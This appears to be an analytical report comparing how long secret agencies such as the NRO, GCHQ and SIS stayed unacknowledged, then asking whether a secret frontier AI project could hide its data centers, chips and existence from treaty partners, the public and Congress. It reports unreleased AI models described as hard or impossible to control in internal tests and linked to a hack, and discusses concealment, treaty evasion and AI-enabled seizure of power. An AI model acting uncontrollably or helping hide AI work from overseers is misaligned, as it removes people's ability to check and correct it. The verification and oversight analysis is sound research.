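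The new leaders created a single contracting center and an accounting system for the whole agency. According to the NRO's own history, which may be biased in the agency's favor, other departments were copying its financial methods by 1999. The reforms did not depend on telling the public more, and the size of the NRO's budget was still classified.

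## How long have other organizations stayed unacknowledged?

How long the NRO stayed secret depends on what one counts, because its budget remained classified after its name became public. The press printed the name in January 1971, nine years and four months after the agency's founding. In September 1992, after 31 years, the government admitted that the agency existed. Officials released details about Corona in 1995 (after 33 years), the ground stations in 2008 (after 47), and the histories of GAMBIT and HEXAGON in 2011 (after 50).

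People often confuse the time until the press knew about an agency, the time until the government admitted it existed, and the time until details came out. The usual figure of 31 years for the NRO counts only the time until the government officially admitted it existed, and for almost 22 of those years anyone could find its name in a library. The figure also doesn't reflect a Pentagon spokesman's private confirmation to a reporter in February 1974, twelve and a half years after the agency was founded.

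The table compares the NRO with five other organizations. Two are American: the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, and the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts and deciphers foreign communications. Government Communications Headquarters (GCHQ) does the same work as the NSA in Britain, and the Communications Security Establishment (CSE) does it in Canada. The Secret Intelligence Service (SIS), also called MI6, runs Britain's spies abroad. The numbers in parentheses are years since founding. The "details" column gives the first substantial official account of an organization's work, powers or staff, and deciding which account counts as substantial is partly a matter of judgment.

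| Organization | Founded | In the press | Acknowledged | Details | Rough size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project | 1942 | Scattered wartime leaks | 1945 (3) | 1945 (3) | Nearly one American in a thousand |
| NSA | 1952 | 1954 (2) | 1957 (5) | 1975 (23) | Part of a force of about 26,000 in 1955 |
| NRO | 1961 | 1971 (9) | 1992 (31) | 1995 (33) | Staff unpublished; 86,000 people had some access to its secrets |
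| GCHQ | 1946 | 1976 (30) | 1983 (37) | 1994 (48) | Unpublished |
| CSE | 1946 | 1974 (27) | 1983 (37) | 1991 (45) | About 580 civilians in 1983 |
| SIS | 1909 | 1932 (23) | 1992 (83) | 1994 (85) | Unpublished |

### Public names for secret work

The NSA went officially unacknowledged for the shortest time of the peacetime agencies. Howe's *The Early History of NSA* dates its name to November 4, 1952. Two years later the government prosecuted an NSA analyst, Joseph Petersen, for keeping secret documents that he had been passing to Dutch intelligence. According to *Cold War I*, an official NSA history, director Ralph Canine insisted on going to court although the interagency board that supervised the agency's work warned that publicity would seriously harm it. The Associated Press then described the agency to newspaper readers as "essentially a radio monitoring service". Reporters still knew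 little, and Time's *Pipeline via Paris* named France, not the Netherlands, as the recipient of the documents.

The NSA appeared in the government's published organization manual in 1957, according to Today in Civil Liberties History's *Secret Truman Order Creates National Security Agency*. Its entry listed "highly specialized technical and coordinating functions", which revealed almost nothing about its work. Richard Russell, chairman of the Senate Armed Services Committee, once had to ask what the agency did.

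The NSA could not hide its name as the NRO later did, because it hired its own mathematicians, engineers and linguists and had to describe itself to strangers. In an interim report, a committee at the NSA (1958) worked out how much the agency could say. Under the existing rules, a statement that the agency intercepted and deciphered the communications of "a foreign government" was unclassified. Naming a Soviet-bloc country made the statement at least Confidential, and naming any other country made it at least Secret. The rules discouraged even the unclassified version in ordinary letters, so the committee proposed a vaguer one. It also recommended letting recruiting brochures give the agency's location, describe its building in general terms and warn applicants about the lie-detector test.

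Employment law also forced Congress to acknowledge the NSA. Civil service rules required agencies to describe and grade their jobs openly, which the NSA could not do. In 1959 Congress passed the first law to name the agency, exempting it from disclosing how many people it employed, or their names, titles and duties. The NRO avoided this problem for three decades by borrowing its staff.

On October 29, 1975, General Lew Allen became the first head of the NSA to testify in public. The year before, he had opposed admitting that the spy satellites existed.

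GCHQ was also publicly known by name, but its stated job was misleadingly narrow. Two NSA defectors, William Martin and Bernon Mitchell, described its arrangements with the NSA at a press conference in Moscow in September 1960, but the British press did not expose its work until the London magazine *Time Out* did in 1976. Ministers referred to GCHQ by name before they admitted what it did. In January 1983 the foreign secretary, Francis Pym, told Parliament that GCHQ did classified work in "communications and communications security", and declined to discuss its funding, according to Hansard (1983), the official record of debates.

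Prime Minister Margaret Thatcher went further on May 12. While reporting to Parliament on Geoffrey Prime, a GCHQ linguist who had spied for the Soviet Union, she said that the agency provided signals intelligence. In a later answer, recorded in Hansard (1984), she called this the first public reference by a minister to that function. The old description was hard to maintain because Thatcher had to explain why Prime's disclosures had done exceptionally grave damage, and he had worked on intercepted signals, not on protecting British ones.

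The figure of 37 years for GCHQ counts from June 1946, when University of Gloucestershire's *100 Years of GCHQ* says the agency changed its name. The historian Richard Aldrich writes in *GCHQ* that the name had served as a cover name and became official only in November 1948, which would make the interval 34 years. Counting from the agency's predecessor, founded in 1919, would make it 63.

Canada's agency was hidden inside a civilian scientific body. It began work in September 1946 as the Communications Branch of the National Research Council, with 62 employees (Wark 2026, *The Communications Security Establishment turns 80*). The American magazine *Ramparts* was the first to name it, but the blog Lux Ex Umbra (2013) credits a CBC television documentary of January 9, 1974, with making it a national issue. The government responded by transferring the branch to the Department of National Defence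 on April 1, 1975, and renaming it the Communications Security Establishment (CSE). An internal history in The Intercept's *Snowden Archive* attributes the transfer to "unwelcome publicity".

The official date of acknowledgment is September 22, 1983, when a minister, Jean-Luc Pépin, described the CSE's work to a Senate committee on Canada's planned new security service. That date is open to question. *The Communications Security Establishment* (Rosen, 1993), a paper written for Canada's parliament, records that another minister told a House of Commons committee in March 1975 about Canada's part in an agreement among five allied countries to share intercepted communications.

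The CSE had 648 staff in 1984–85 and 826 five years later, according to numbers that came out in 1991 through the board that handled labor relations in the public service. The CSE did not publish its budget, but one of its officials told parliament that protecting government communications took 20 or 22 percent of it, or about $20 to $25 million. Rosen used these figures to calculate a total budget of $100 to $125 million. The agency had no law setting out its powers until December 2001, according to CSE's *Timeline*.

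### The service that did not exist

Britain treated SIS more as the United States treated the NRO. According to MI5, SIS and the domestic security service began in October 1909 as a single bureau with two officers. When the novelist Compton Mackenzie described SIS's wartime work in a 1932 memoir, the government prosecuted him. Officials still refused to admit that Britain had a foreign spy service in peacetime. History News Network's *Lady Thatcher opposed official recognition of MI6* reports that in 1978, when James Callaghan's government considered releasing postwar papers that mentioned SIS, Thatcher, then in opposition, wrote to him that one should "never admit to anything unless you have to".

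As prime minister, Thatcher received the opposite advice in 1981, when the Security Commission, which reviewed lapses in government security, recommended acknowledging SIS. According to Lomas's *Security, scandal and the Security Commission report, 1981*, the commission argued that acknowledgment would help recruitment, end a pretense and spare officials awkward questions from journalists. A working party of officials had already argued for silence because they expected an admission to lead to questions about the service's money, control and oversight. American opponents of naming the NRO had made the same prediction in 1974. Thatcher's government sided with the officials and released only a summary of the commission's report, which left out the recommendation on SIS.

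The government has never said how large SIS was at the time, but Lomas's figures suggest an upper limit. About 22,400 posts in the Ministry of Defence, the Foreign Office and the intelligence agencies required the strictest vetting. If everyone at SIS and GCHQ held such a post, the two agencies together had fewer than 22,400 staff.

John Major, Thatcher's successor, acknowledged the "continuing existence" of SIS on May 6, 1992, and named its chief, Sir Colin McColl. In *Mr Major's Commons Statement on the Loyal Address*, Major (1992) explained that the admission was part of a program of more open government and that a law on the service would follow. The admission did not come after a recent failure. Major distinguished between acknowledging that SIS existed and commenting on its operations, as American officials had tried to do with satellites. Lomas dates the acknowledgment to 1994, but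 that was the year of the Intelligence Services Act, which defined the service's functions in law.

### The Manhattan Project

The Manhattan Project was the largest and shortest-lived of these secrets. In the Federation of American Scientists' *We Don't Need Another Manhattan Project*, the historian Alex Wellerstein describes how the secrecy worked. Vannevar Bush, the scientist who ran the early research, warned President Roosevelt that defending a budget request before Congress would be "ruinous to the essential secrecy". Roosevelt paid for the early work from discretionary funds. Later, as with the NRO, officials told a few legislators, who approved the money and kept their colleagues quiet. The cost rose from an estimated $400 million to about $2 billion, and most workers never knew what they were making.

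About 80 percent of the Manhattan Project's money went to two sites, at Oak Ridge in Tennessee and Hanford in Washington State. The government could hide the purpose of the sites, though not construction on that scale. The wartime Office of Censorship also asked newspapers and broadcasters not to mention atomic energy, which was help that no peacetime agency had. Even so, Wellerstein writes that there were many high-profile leaks, and that Germany and Japan missed them mainly because their intelligence services barely functioned inside the United States.

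*Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance*, a study based largely on histories of the bomb, estimates that spies passed about 10,000 pages to Moscow. It argues that the Manhattan Project's leaders cared more about avoiding oversight at home than about stopping espionage. Stalin therefore learned of the bomb before most of Congress did, and a fourth interval, the time until the adversary knew, was the shortest in this case.

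The government announced the Manhattan Project on August 6, 1945, when it used the bomb on Hiroshima. Five days later it published the Smyth Report, a detailed official account of how the project worked. General Leslie Groves, who directed the project and was famously strict about security, approved the release partly to protect what remained secret. Tens of thousands of former employees were about to start talking, and a published account would show them what they could and could not discuss. The NRO's managers later expected disclosure to make their remaining secrets harder to protect.

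Groves's method helped Soviet engineers, who used the report as a checklist of problems to solve. The historian Michael Gordin, whom the study quotes, judges that Groves's critics were "more right than wrong" about how much the report revealed.

### What the dates can explain

Long intervals before acknowledgment are weaker evidence of good secrecy than they seem. Four of the five peacetime acknowledgments came in 1983 or 1992. Britain acknowledged GCHQ's intelligence work in May 1983, and Canada acknowledged the CSE that September. Britain acknowledged SIS in May 1992, and the United States acknowledged the NRO that September. SIS stayed unacknowledged 52 years longer than the NRO because it was founded 52 years earlier.

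These governments also influenced one another. The three signals agencies shared intelligence under a common agreement, and the NRO consulted Britain before its own announcement. The six cases therefore provide less evidence than six unrelated ones would. Because all of them come from three allied democracies, they provide little evidence about secrecy in other kinds of state.

A more basic problem is that the table can include only secrets that have ended. Suppose governments founded a hundred secret agencies in 1960, and each had a 2 percent chance of becoming public each year. On average they would stay hidden for 50 years. By 2026 about 74 would have become public, after an average of only 26 years, and a historian who studied those 74 would underestimate the true average by almost half. The table could also overestimate the average, because lists like this one rarely include secret offices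 that a newspaper exposed within a few months or that closed before anyone noticed them. Nobody knows how many agencies are missing for either reason, so we can't tell whether the NRO's 31 years were typical.

Size explains part of the pattern. The Manhattan Project and the NSA employed many people and were officially acknowledged soonest. But Canada's few hundred codebreakers stayed unacknowledged no longer than the much larger GCHQ, and the NRO stayed unacknowledged for 31 years although tens of thousands of people had some access to its secrets.

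Visible sites seem to have mattered less. GCHQ moved to Cheltenham in the early 1950s and kept its intelligence work there unacknowledged for another three decades. An organization in a large building needs a public name and an explanation for being there, but the explanation can be incomplete. The NRO had no headquarters building of its own for most of the time it was secret, which helps explain why it didn't need a public name either.

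The best explanation for the timing is that governments acknowledged these organizations when they needed something from the public, a court or a legislature. The NSA needed recruits and an exemption from employment law. Thatcher had to account for a spy. Canada's parliament was considering a new security law, Congress was writing the NRO into a bill, and Major wanted a statute for SIS. Truman could not keep the atomic bomb secret once he had used it.

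That inference is still weak, because such a need is easy to find once the date of the admission is known. SIS needed recruits in 1981, and an official commission said so, but the government did not acknowledge the service for another eleven years.

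## Could the data centers of a secret AI organization be hidden?

The NRO had no headquarters building for most of the time it was secret, because its staff worked in other agencies' offices. An AI organization could do the same, but it would also need data centers, and the largest are hard to overlook. Meta is planning one called Hyperion with a capacity of one gigawatt, about the output of a nuclear reactor.

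### Chips, power and suppliers

An AI data center holds racks of specialized chips, connected by a fast network so that thousands of them can train one model. Analysts measure its capacity in H100-equivalents, each the computing power of one Nvidia H100 chip. An H100 can draw 700 watts. The rest of the server, the network and the cooling nearly double that, so a common rule of thumb is 130 megawatts for every 100,000 chips. A cluster of 500,000 H100s would need about 650 megawatts, roughly what half a million American homes use.

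Other ratios of power to chips give somewhat higher or lower figures. The AI company xAI's Colossus data center in Memphis, Tennessee, has 200,000 chips and an expected capacity of 300 megawatts, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*. That is 150 megawatts per 100,000 chips. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) assume about 100 megawatts for the same number of chips in *How to Catch a GPU*, a survey of ways to enforce AI treaties. At these ratios, 500,000 chips would need 500 to 750 megawatts.

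Newer chips need much less electricity for the same work. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2025) cites an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that performance per watt rises about 1.6 times a year. At that rate, chips two years newer than the H100 would do the work of 500,000 H100s with about 250 megawatts, and chips four years newer would need about 100 megawatts. The H100 went on sale in 2022, so 100 megawatts is a rough estimate for the best chips of late 2026, though many sites contain several generations of chips.

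A fixed amount of computing therefore becomes easier to hide each year, but a frontier organization has to keep up with rivals who are buying the same new chips. Epoch AI's *How big could an AI Manhattan Project get* calculates that a national project drawing on all American spending on AI hardware could assemble about 27 million H100-equivalents. Even at the efficiency projected for late 2026, that hardware would use more than five gigawatts.

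Nearly all this electricity turns into heat, so a large site needs cooling equipment to match. It also needs substations and backup generators. A data center usually takes 18 to 30 months to go from first plans to operation. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), by the consultancy Gladstone AI, argues that a secure American project would need a new data center with security built in from the start, because nobody can add it properly later. A government would be likely to attract less public attention by using an existing commercial data center, but if Gladstone is right, the project would then be more exposed to foreign spies.

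The chips come from very few companies. TSMC in Taiwan makes almost all advanced processors and dominates the packaging step that joins them to their memory. Only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron produce the memory, and only ASML in the Netherlands makes the lithography machines that print the finest circuits. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that nobody could build a covert factory for frontier chips today. A secret organization would have to get its chips from this supply chain, directly or through someone else.

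### What pictures from above show

Corona's best camera had a resolution of about six feet. An analyst can now buy images with a resolution of 50 centimeters, more than three times as sharp, at prices starting at about $15 per square kilometer. These images show the main parts of a large data center. The computers sit in a very big hall, usually with a flat, pale roof. Outside, there are substations, rows of backup generators, cooling towers with fans several feet across, and sometimes gas turbines with round exhaust stacks. A hall of similar size with only trucks and loading bays along its edges is probably a warehouse.

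The Federation of American Scientists tested what such pictures could add to official statements. One case was a data center in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates, where Khazna planned 20 halls of five megawatts each. A picture from May 2024 showed two construction yards, five months before Khazna announced the project. On October 15 the company said it had broken ground, and a free, fairly coarse picture taken the previous day confirmed this.

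Khazna's later statements were less accurate. On April 21, 2025, it reported that the steel structures were complete, but a picture taken on April 3 showed unfinished foundations, and the steel was only nearing completion in August. The analyst acknowledges that the company may have meant something else by "steel structures". Khazna's first schedule was also too optimistic. It had promised to start operating by the third quarter of 2025, but in April it moved completion of the initial phase to December 2026.

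The second case was Colossus in Memphis. The local utility had published a satellite picture marking two of the site's substations, one supplying 8 megawatts and the other designed for 150. The analyst noticed a third, about the same size as the larger one. Because the utility had disclosed the larger one's capacity, the analyst could infer that the third would also supply about 150 megawatts. The utility's public statements supported this.

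Pictures also revealed extra gas turbines at xAI's site. The company had permission for 15 temporary turbines, but a flight that critics commissioned in the spring of 2025 photographed 35. After public complaints, xAI began removing the extra ones. It received approval for 15 permanent turbines in July, and a satellite picture from October showed 12. Critics could charter a plane because the site was in their own country. A foreign government that wanted aerial pictures would face the problem the CIA had with the U-2, and would normally have to rely on satellites.

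Epoch AI has applied similar methods to more than a dozen large sites, combining satellite pictures with building permits and company statements. Its analysts count the cooling units, estimate how much heat they can remove, and use that to estimate how much electricity the site can use. For Colossus this gives 200 to 500 megawatts, a range that includes the published figure of 300 but is too wide to be precise. The pictures don't show how fast the fans are turning, and some Amazon data centers have no clear cooling equipment to count.

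Even an exact power figure would leave the amount of computing uncertain, because the roof hides which chips are inside. At the rates given above, 100 megawatts could run about 77,000 H100s, or newer chips with as much computing power as 500,000 H100s.

Local politics also draws attention to data centers. The Federation of American Scientists reports some public backlash around the world against building them, because of concerns about AI itself and the strain on electricity and water supplies. Local campaigns can publicize a site's location and its demands on the grid before construction starts, but they do not reveal which models it will run.

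### Searching for an undeclared site

In Ajman and Memphis, analysts knew where to look. The Federation of American Scientists doubts they could find such a site without that knowledge, because the buildings may be too generic to recognize. Koopmanschap and Barten, however, think satellites can reliably detect a data center above 10 megawatts, or about 10,000 H100-equivalents, if nobody is trying to hide it. Their main evidence is an image classifier that the researcher Joshua Clymer built in 2025. It recognized every data center above 10 megawatts in its test sample and missed the four smaller ones.

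They acknowledge that this is a single analysis. Recognizing a data center in a picture is also easier than searching a whole country for one. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that a country has 100,000 large buildings and one of them is a secret data center. A classifier that recognized every data center but wrongly flagged 1 percent of other buildings would flag the secret data center and about 1,000 other buildings. Analysts would need other evidence to determine which one was the data center.

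Smaller sites are harder to find, partly because there are more of them. In a 2023 survey that Koopmanschap and Barten use, Pilz and Heim estimated that the world had 335 to 1,325 data centers above 10 megawatts and 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 megawatts. The cooling equipment at smaller sites is also more like that of ordinary commercial buildings. Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out the existence of an actively hidden site with even 100,000 H100-equivalents, though they think it would be difficult to conceal.

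Proposals for AI treaties therefore combine several methods.

| Method | What it can establish | What it cannot establish |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite and aerial pictures | Location, size, building progress and approximate power | Which chips are inside, who uses them and for what |
| Electricity records | A large, steady demand at a particular place | Whether AI is causing the demand |
| Supply-chain records | How many chips the makers sold, and often to whom | Where every chip is now and what it is doing |
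| Human sources | The purpose of a site and who controls it | That no other site exists, if nobody comes forward |
| Inspections | What is inside a building, and with the right equipment what it is computing | Anything about places inspectors don't know of or cannot enter |

Electricity records can help investigators find a hidden data center because AI chips often run day and night, while most commercial buildings use less power when people go home. But cryptocurrency mines, telephone exchanges and some factories also use power steadily. The US government's energy statisticians have identified 137 cryptocurrency mining sites with a combined capacity of about 10,000 megawatts, including individual sites as large as 500 megawatts. Investigators also need the utility's cooperation, which a foreign government may forbid.

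Human sources can explain what a building is for, which pictures cannot do. But tens of thousands of people had some access to the NRO's secrets, and few of them talked. A smaller site also has fewer employees who might talk.

Inspectors can look inside a data center if the country lets them in. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker and colleagues, 2025) proposes checking declared data centers for hidden rooms and installing cameras to show whether anyone moves or tampers with the chips. Satellite pictures, news reports and suppliers' records could help inspectors choose other places to visit. Baker and colleagues also warn that developers are getting better at spreading training across many smaller clusters, so finding the biggest buildings may not be enough.

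Heat sensors may improve the search, because ordinary satellite pictures are better at tracking construction than at showing whether a finished site is busy. In March 2026, the company SatVu launched a satellite that can measure heat at a resolution of up to 3.5 meters. The Federation of American Scientists suggests using such heat images to study warm walls, cooling units and substations at working data centers.

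### Following the chips

Scher and Thiergart would start by tracking chips from the factory, since all advanced chips pass through a handful of factories. They doubt that anyone can detect every secret data center from its power or cooling. A developer could spread the work over smaller sites, and hundreds of existing data centers have enough power for a secret cluster.

Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier chips to the companies that own them, according to Koopmanschap and Barten. Of the rest, it attributes about 1.1 million to China and 3.4 million to smaller companies and unknown owners. They expect that further work could trace many of these too, leaving on the order of a million untraced. That is a rough upper limit on the size of a cluster without a known owner.

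Locating the chips is a separate problem. Epoch AI's catalogue of large data centers covers only 15 percent of the world total. It is limited to sites big enough to verify from public sources, so a more thorough search would find others.

Sales records can miss large numbers of smuggled chips. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates, with 90 percent confidence, that smugglers brought AI chips equivalent to between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100s into China through 2025, despite American export controls. The median estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of China's AI computing. Indictments and investigative reports supply evidence for nearly 300,000, so the lower end of the range is well supported, but the higher figures depend on how much smuggling went undetected.

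Researchers who follow individual shipments find much smaller quantities. C4ADS (2026), a nonprofit that investigates illicit trade, used government, customs and company records to trace 50 shipments, worth about $13.4 million, through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and China between 2023 and 2025. It also identified 56 restricted chips that Chinese universities and research institutes had bought for $1.7 million, or about $30,000 each. At that price, the 50 shipments would have contained fewer than 500 chips. Such records can prove that a particular buyer broke the rules, but they are a poor basis for estimating the total.

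American authorities have also secretly placed location trackers in some shipments of AI chips, according to two people cited in OODA Loop's *US embeds trackers in AI chip shipments to catch diversions to China*. They did so only where they already suspected diversion, so the trackers could not show where all the other chips went.

These methods assume the buyer is hiding from the country that controls the supply. If the American government set up a secret AI organization, its suppliers could deliver chips legally and keep quiet, as Lockheed and Itek did about Corona. The limit of about a million untraced chips would not apply, because the organization could use chips that Epoch AI had already attributed to a known company.

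### Evading a treaty partner

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario published in July 2026, provides the best-known estimate of how much computing a country could hide. In the scenario, the United States and China agree in 2029 to slow the race to superintelligence, meaning AI smarter than humans in every way. They open their AI research to inspection and enforce limits on development. A supplement on covert projects considers how China might cheat by keeping some of its chips out of the agreement.

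China could divert an estimated 0.1 to 1.4 percent of the world's AI computing (80 percent confidence interval) without the United States getting unambiguous evidence of a violation. The estimate assumes that China starts a year before the agreement and diverts the computing competently, and that the United States competently follows the paper's recommended policies.

The scenario has about 200 million H100-equivalents in the world at the start of 2029, so the range would be 200,000 to 2.8 million. The secret project in the story has about 500,000, or one four-hundredth of the world total. This is as many as in the 650-megawatt example, though by 2029 newer chips would need far less power to do the same work. The project's data center would be large by the standards of a few years earlier.

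The project would therefore struggle to stay at the frontier. The authors think that computing power is a main source of progress in AI, and that a covert team with so little of it would advance slowly unless it learned of better methods from elsewhere. Their estimate is better evidence that China could hide some chips than that it could hide a leading AI organization.

Unambiguous evidence is also a demanding standard, because American intelligence might suspect a site for years without being able to prove what it was. The range describes what China could divert before the agreement begins, and the authors think the United States would probably discover a project of that size later. In the scenario, better lie detectors and new ways of checking AI work help rule out hidden projects by 2040, but nobody can count on either yet.

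In *Plan A*, a list of suggestions for further research, Larsen (2026), who co-wrote the scenario, says many on the team had different intuitions about covert projects and were still substantially uncertain. The estimate comes from modeling, since no country has yet been bound by an AI treaty.

### A visible building with an unknown purpose

China would have to hide its chips from an American government with treaty rights, spy satellites and a strong reason to search. A government that wants to keep an AI organization secret only from its own public can let people see the building, because a data center that trains secret models has the same halls, substations and cooling towers as one that serves commercial customers. The critics in Memphis could count xAI's turbines from the air, but they could not tell from this which models the data center was training.

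The NRO built its Virginia headquarters under a contractor's name, so passing drivers could see the towers without knowing who they were for.

A public explanation still has to fit what people can observe, and fewer innocent purposes would explain a larger data center. Baker and colleagues point out that a major AI company claiming to spend $1 billion of computing on weather simulations would look suspicious, because the simulations would not seem to need that much. Discoverer, Corona's scientific cover, had a similar weakness, since specialists could compare the launches with the science they were supposed to produce.

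A government could also admit that a site does classified computing and refuse to say more, as the Air Force did with its weather satellites in 1972. Reporters would then know where the data center was and roughly how much power it used, and they could ask in public who was using the site.

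## Could a frontier AI organization stay officially unacknowledged?

A government that wanted to hide who was using a data center could create a new agency and classify its name, as the United States did with the NRO. It could also run the work as an unacknowledged program inside a publicly known department, such as the Department of Defense. More simply, a known company or agency could say nothing about its best models.

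Classifying an organization's name hides the whole organization. An unacknowledged program hides one activity of an organization whose name, leaders and headquarters are public. A company with undisclosed models hides only what those models can do, and at least two companies already have such models.

### Models that companies keep to themselves

In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, published by the news site Axios on November 24, Mills (2026) reported that the two companies hold models far more powerful than any they have released. More than two dozen people familiar with the companies' internal debates said that the models had been difficult or impossible to control in internal tests, and that staff were debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use. Some thought the companies should stop training new ones. OpenAI replied that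 it had adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases, and Anthropic replied that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe". In their replies, neither company denied that the stronger models exist.

Some capabilities of unreleased models were already public. An Anthropic mathematician had used one to present a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a problem about prime numbers that had been open for more than 150 years. Mills also holds unreleased models responsible for a hack of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. An owner can keep quiet about a capability, but using it or having an accident with it attracts attention.

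On December 5, 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI published a joint statement about a more sensitive capability (Anthropic, 2026). While testing unreleased models, researchers at the two companies had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies had promptly told the US government and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when. They withheld the names of the affected algorithms, their methods and the exact dates of the discoveries.

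In the language of the satellite debates, the companies admitted the "fact of" the discoveries but withheld most "facts about" them. They said only that the work took place "in recent months", so outsiders can't work out how long the secret lasted. But two companies and a government evidently kept an important AI capability quiet for some time. They disclosed it for the familiar reason that they needed something from the public. People who run computer systems have to replace the vulnerable cryptography, and they are unlikely to hurry without being told why.

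A company that keeps its models secret in this way has few reporting duties. The laws on secret programs apply to the government's own activities, not to research that a company pays for itself. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) recounts that a 2023 order by President Biden required developers to tell the government when they planned to train very large models and to share safety test results. The order stopped applying in January 2025. Even while it was in force, the government could know about a model without the public knowing.

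### Whom the government must tell

A special access program is a classified program with stricter limits on access than its classification level normally requires. The Department of Defense's *Management, Administration, and Oversight of DoD Special Access Programs* (2024) divides these programs into two types. Officials may admit that an acknowledged program exists, although its details are classified, but they may confirm an unacknowledged program only to people authorized to know about it. The secretary of defense can also "waive" an unacknowledged program, limiting what Congress hears about it, if normal reporting would harm national security.

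Congress wrote the reporting rules for special access programs in 1987 and added the most important one in 1990. Under the U.S. Code's *Title 10—Armed Forces*, the Pentagon may not start such a program until it has notified the defense committees and 30 days have passed. These are the armed services and appropriations committees of both chambers and the appropriations committees' defense subcommittees. The rule took effect in October 1991, thirty years after the NRO was founded. The Pentagon must also normally give the committees 14 days' notice before declassifying anything about a program, so they should learn of an acknowledgment before the public does.

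Members of these committees may know about any ordinary program in their committee's area. Few staff can help them, because only one professional staff member from each party on each committee may have the same access, and members' personal staff may have none. For a waived program, only each committee's chair, senior minority member, staff directors and one security manager may have access. The Federation of American Scientists (2013) counted eight legislators with this access, which matches the leaders of the four full committees. The law lists the two subcommittees separately, and including their leaders could raise the total to twelve. The leaders of the intelligence committees may also learn of a waived program if it concerns intelligence.

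The secretary can waive requirements for what annual reports and declassification notices must contain, but the U.S. Code does not extend that power to the 30-day notice. Read literally, the law requires the notice even for a waived program, though it does not specify how much the notice must reveal. The notice matters more now than when Congress created it because the requirement for annual reports, which covered each program's cost, ended in December 2021, according to a note in the Code.

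The intelligence agencies call their equivalents controlled access programs. Some of these are also unacknowledged, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlled Access Programs of the Intelligence Community* (2022). A 2022 law requires an agency to notify Congress before setting up a controlled access program, and requires briefings on each program at least twice a year. Several other departments report their special access programs to congressional committees under the U.S. Code's *Reports relating to certain special access programs and similar programs*.

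The 2022 law also covered the parts of government that the older rules had missed. The U.S. Code's *Congressional oversight of sensitive programs not covered by other provisions of law* requires any such body to notify the two party leaders in each chamber and wait 30 days before starting a secret program, and to brief them before spending money on it. The rule applies even if the President ordered the program.

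A new AI agency with a classified name would therefore probably fall under one of these laws wherever the government put it. Gilpatric founded the NRO with a letter, but an official who tried this today would have to notify at least four legislators and then wait a month. A similarly small number of legislators knew about the NRO at first. The laws allow the government to keep an AI program secret from the public and almost every legislator, but not from all of Congress.

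They also leave Congress dependent on what officials choose to explain. The Department of Defense's *Special Access Program Policy* (2024) forbids contractors and their employees to give program material to members of Congress without approval from the Pentagon's special access office. Many researchers on a secret AI program would probably be contractors. But the U.S. Code requires some secrecy agreements to state that they do not bar disclosures to Congress. A researcher who wanted to warn a senator about a dangerous model could face conflicting rules.

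Secret programs have also gone badly wrong. The Federation of American Scientists cites the A-12, a naval aircraft that the Pentagon abandoned after spending billions of dollars. Another program, Timber Wind, whose existence was once classified, tried to build a nuclear-powered rocket for missile defense. In 1991 the House Armed Services Committee concluded that the special access system was harming the national security it was supposed to support. The Pentagon has since standardized its management of these programs, but outsiders can't tell whether the results have improved.

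### A few hundred researchers

*The Project*, a chapter of Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2024 series *Situational Awareness*, is the best-known forecast of a government AI project. Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted that the US government would take charge of the race to superintelligence by 2027 or 2028. He argued that private companies could not protect their work from Chinese spies, and that no chief executive should command something so powerful. He thought the government was more likely to form a joint venture with AI companies and cloud providers, working with them much as the Pentagon works with Lockheed Martin, than to nationalize the companies outright.

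A core team of "a few hundred researchers" would move to a secure location and accept extreme vetting, constant monitoring and less freedom to leave.

A team of this size is small compared with organizations that governments have already hidden, such as Canada's CSE. AI researchers could also copy the NRO's cover by remaining employees of a well-known company, in a division with a dull name.

AI could further reduce the number of people who know the secret by doing much of the research itself. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that each person who knows has a one-in-a-thousand chance of revealing it in any year, independently of everyone else. With 1,000 people, the chance of a disclosure within a year is 63 percent. With 100 people, it is about 10 percent, and it takes ten years to reach 63 percent.

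Real leaks are less regular than this, and the NRO kept its name out of the press for years even though many people had access to its secrets. But the example shows why automation could matter more than better security rules.

Aschenbrenner expects AI to have automated most jobs at the AI companies by the time of superintelligence. He mentions this as a danger because a chief executive who wanted to seize power would no longer need the employees' cooperation. The same danger exists inside a secret government project, since replacing the people who might leak with AI also removes the people who might refuse an order.

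The government may already have the power to start such a project without a new law. Hastings-Woodhouse points to the Defense Production Act, which lets the President make companies accept contracts needed for national defense and control the supply of essential materials. The government could take most of the advanced chips, which would in effect stop anyone else from training a frontier model. This would be hard to do quietly, since every company that lost its chips would want to know why. Taking the chips without the approval of Congress or the courts is also legally contested, and a lawsuit could expose the project.

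Aschenbrenner's forecast supports secret research much better than it supports a secret organization. He described a project that everyone would know about, but whose methods and models would be secret. He expected Congress to provide trillions of dollars and American allies to join in. He also noted that Congress had not known about the Manhattan Project, advised against repeating this, and suggested that the Senate confirm the project's main officials. He expected the project to begin between late 2026 and 2028, a period that has only just started.

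### How AI differs from satellites

The table compares the NRO before 1992 with an organization trying to hide frontier AI work today. The last column separates what is known about AI from inferences about how a secret organization would fare.

| Condition | NRO, 1961–1992 | Frontier AI | Basis for the AI column |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff | Borrowed from the Air Force, CIA and Navy, with little public profile | Perhaps a few hundred core researchers, many known in their field | The number is a forecast; their visibility is inference |
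| Suppliers | A small group of contractors used to secret work | A few makers of advanced chips, which also supply the rest of the industry | Known; whether they would keep a secret is inference |
| Customers | Cleared analysts, officers and officials | The public for released models, but possibly only cleared users for a secret one | Known for released models; inference for secret ones |
| Private competitors | None with comparable satellites for most of the period | At least two companies with similar capabilities | Known |
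| Press | Printed the name in 1971, then rarely followed it up | Found more than two dozen sources for one article about unreleased models | Known for companies; inference for a classified program |
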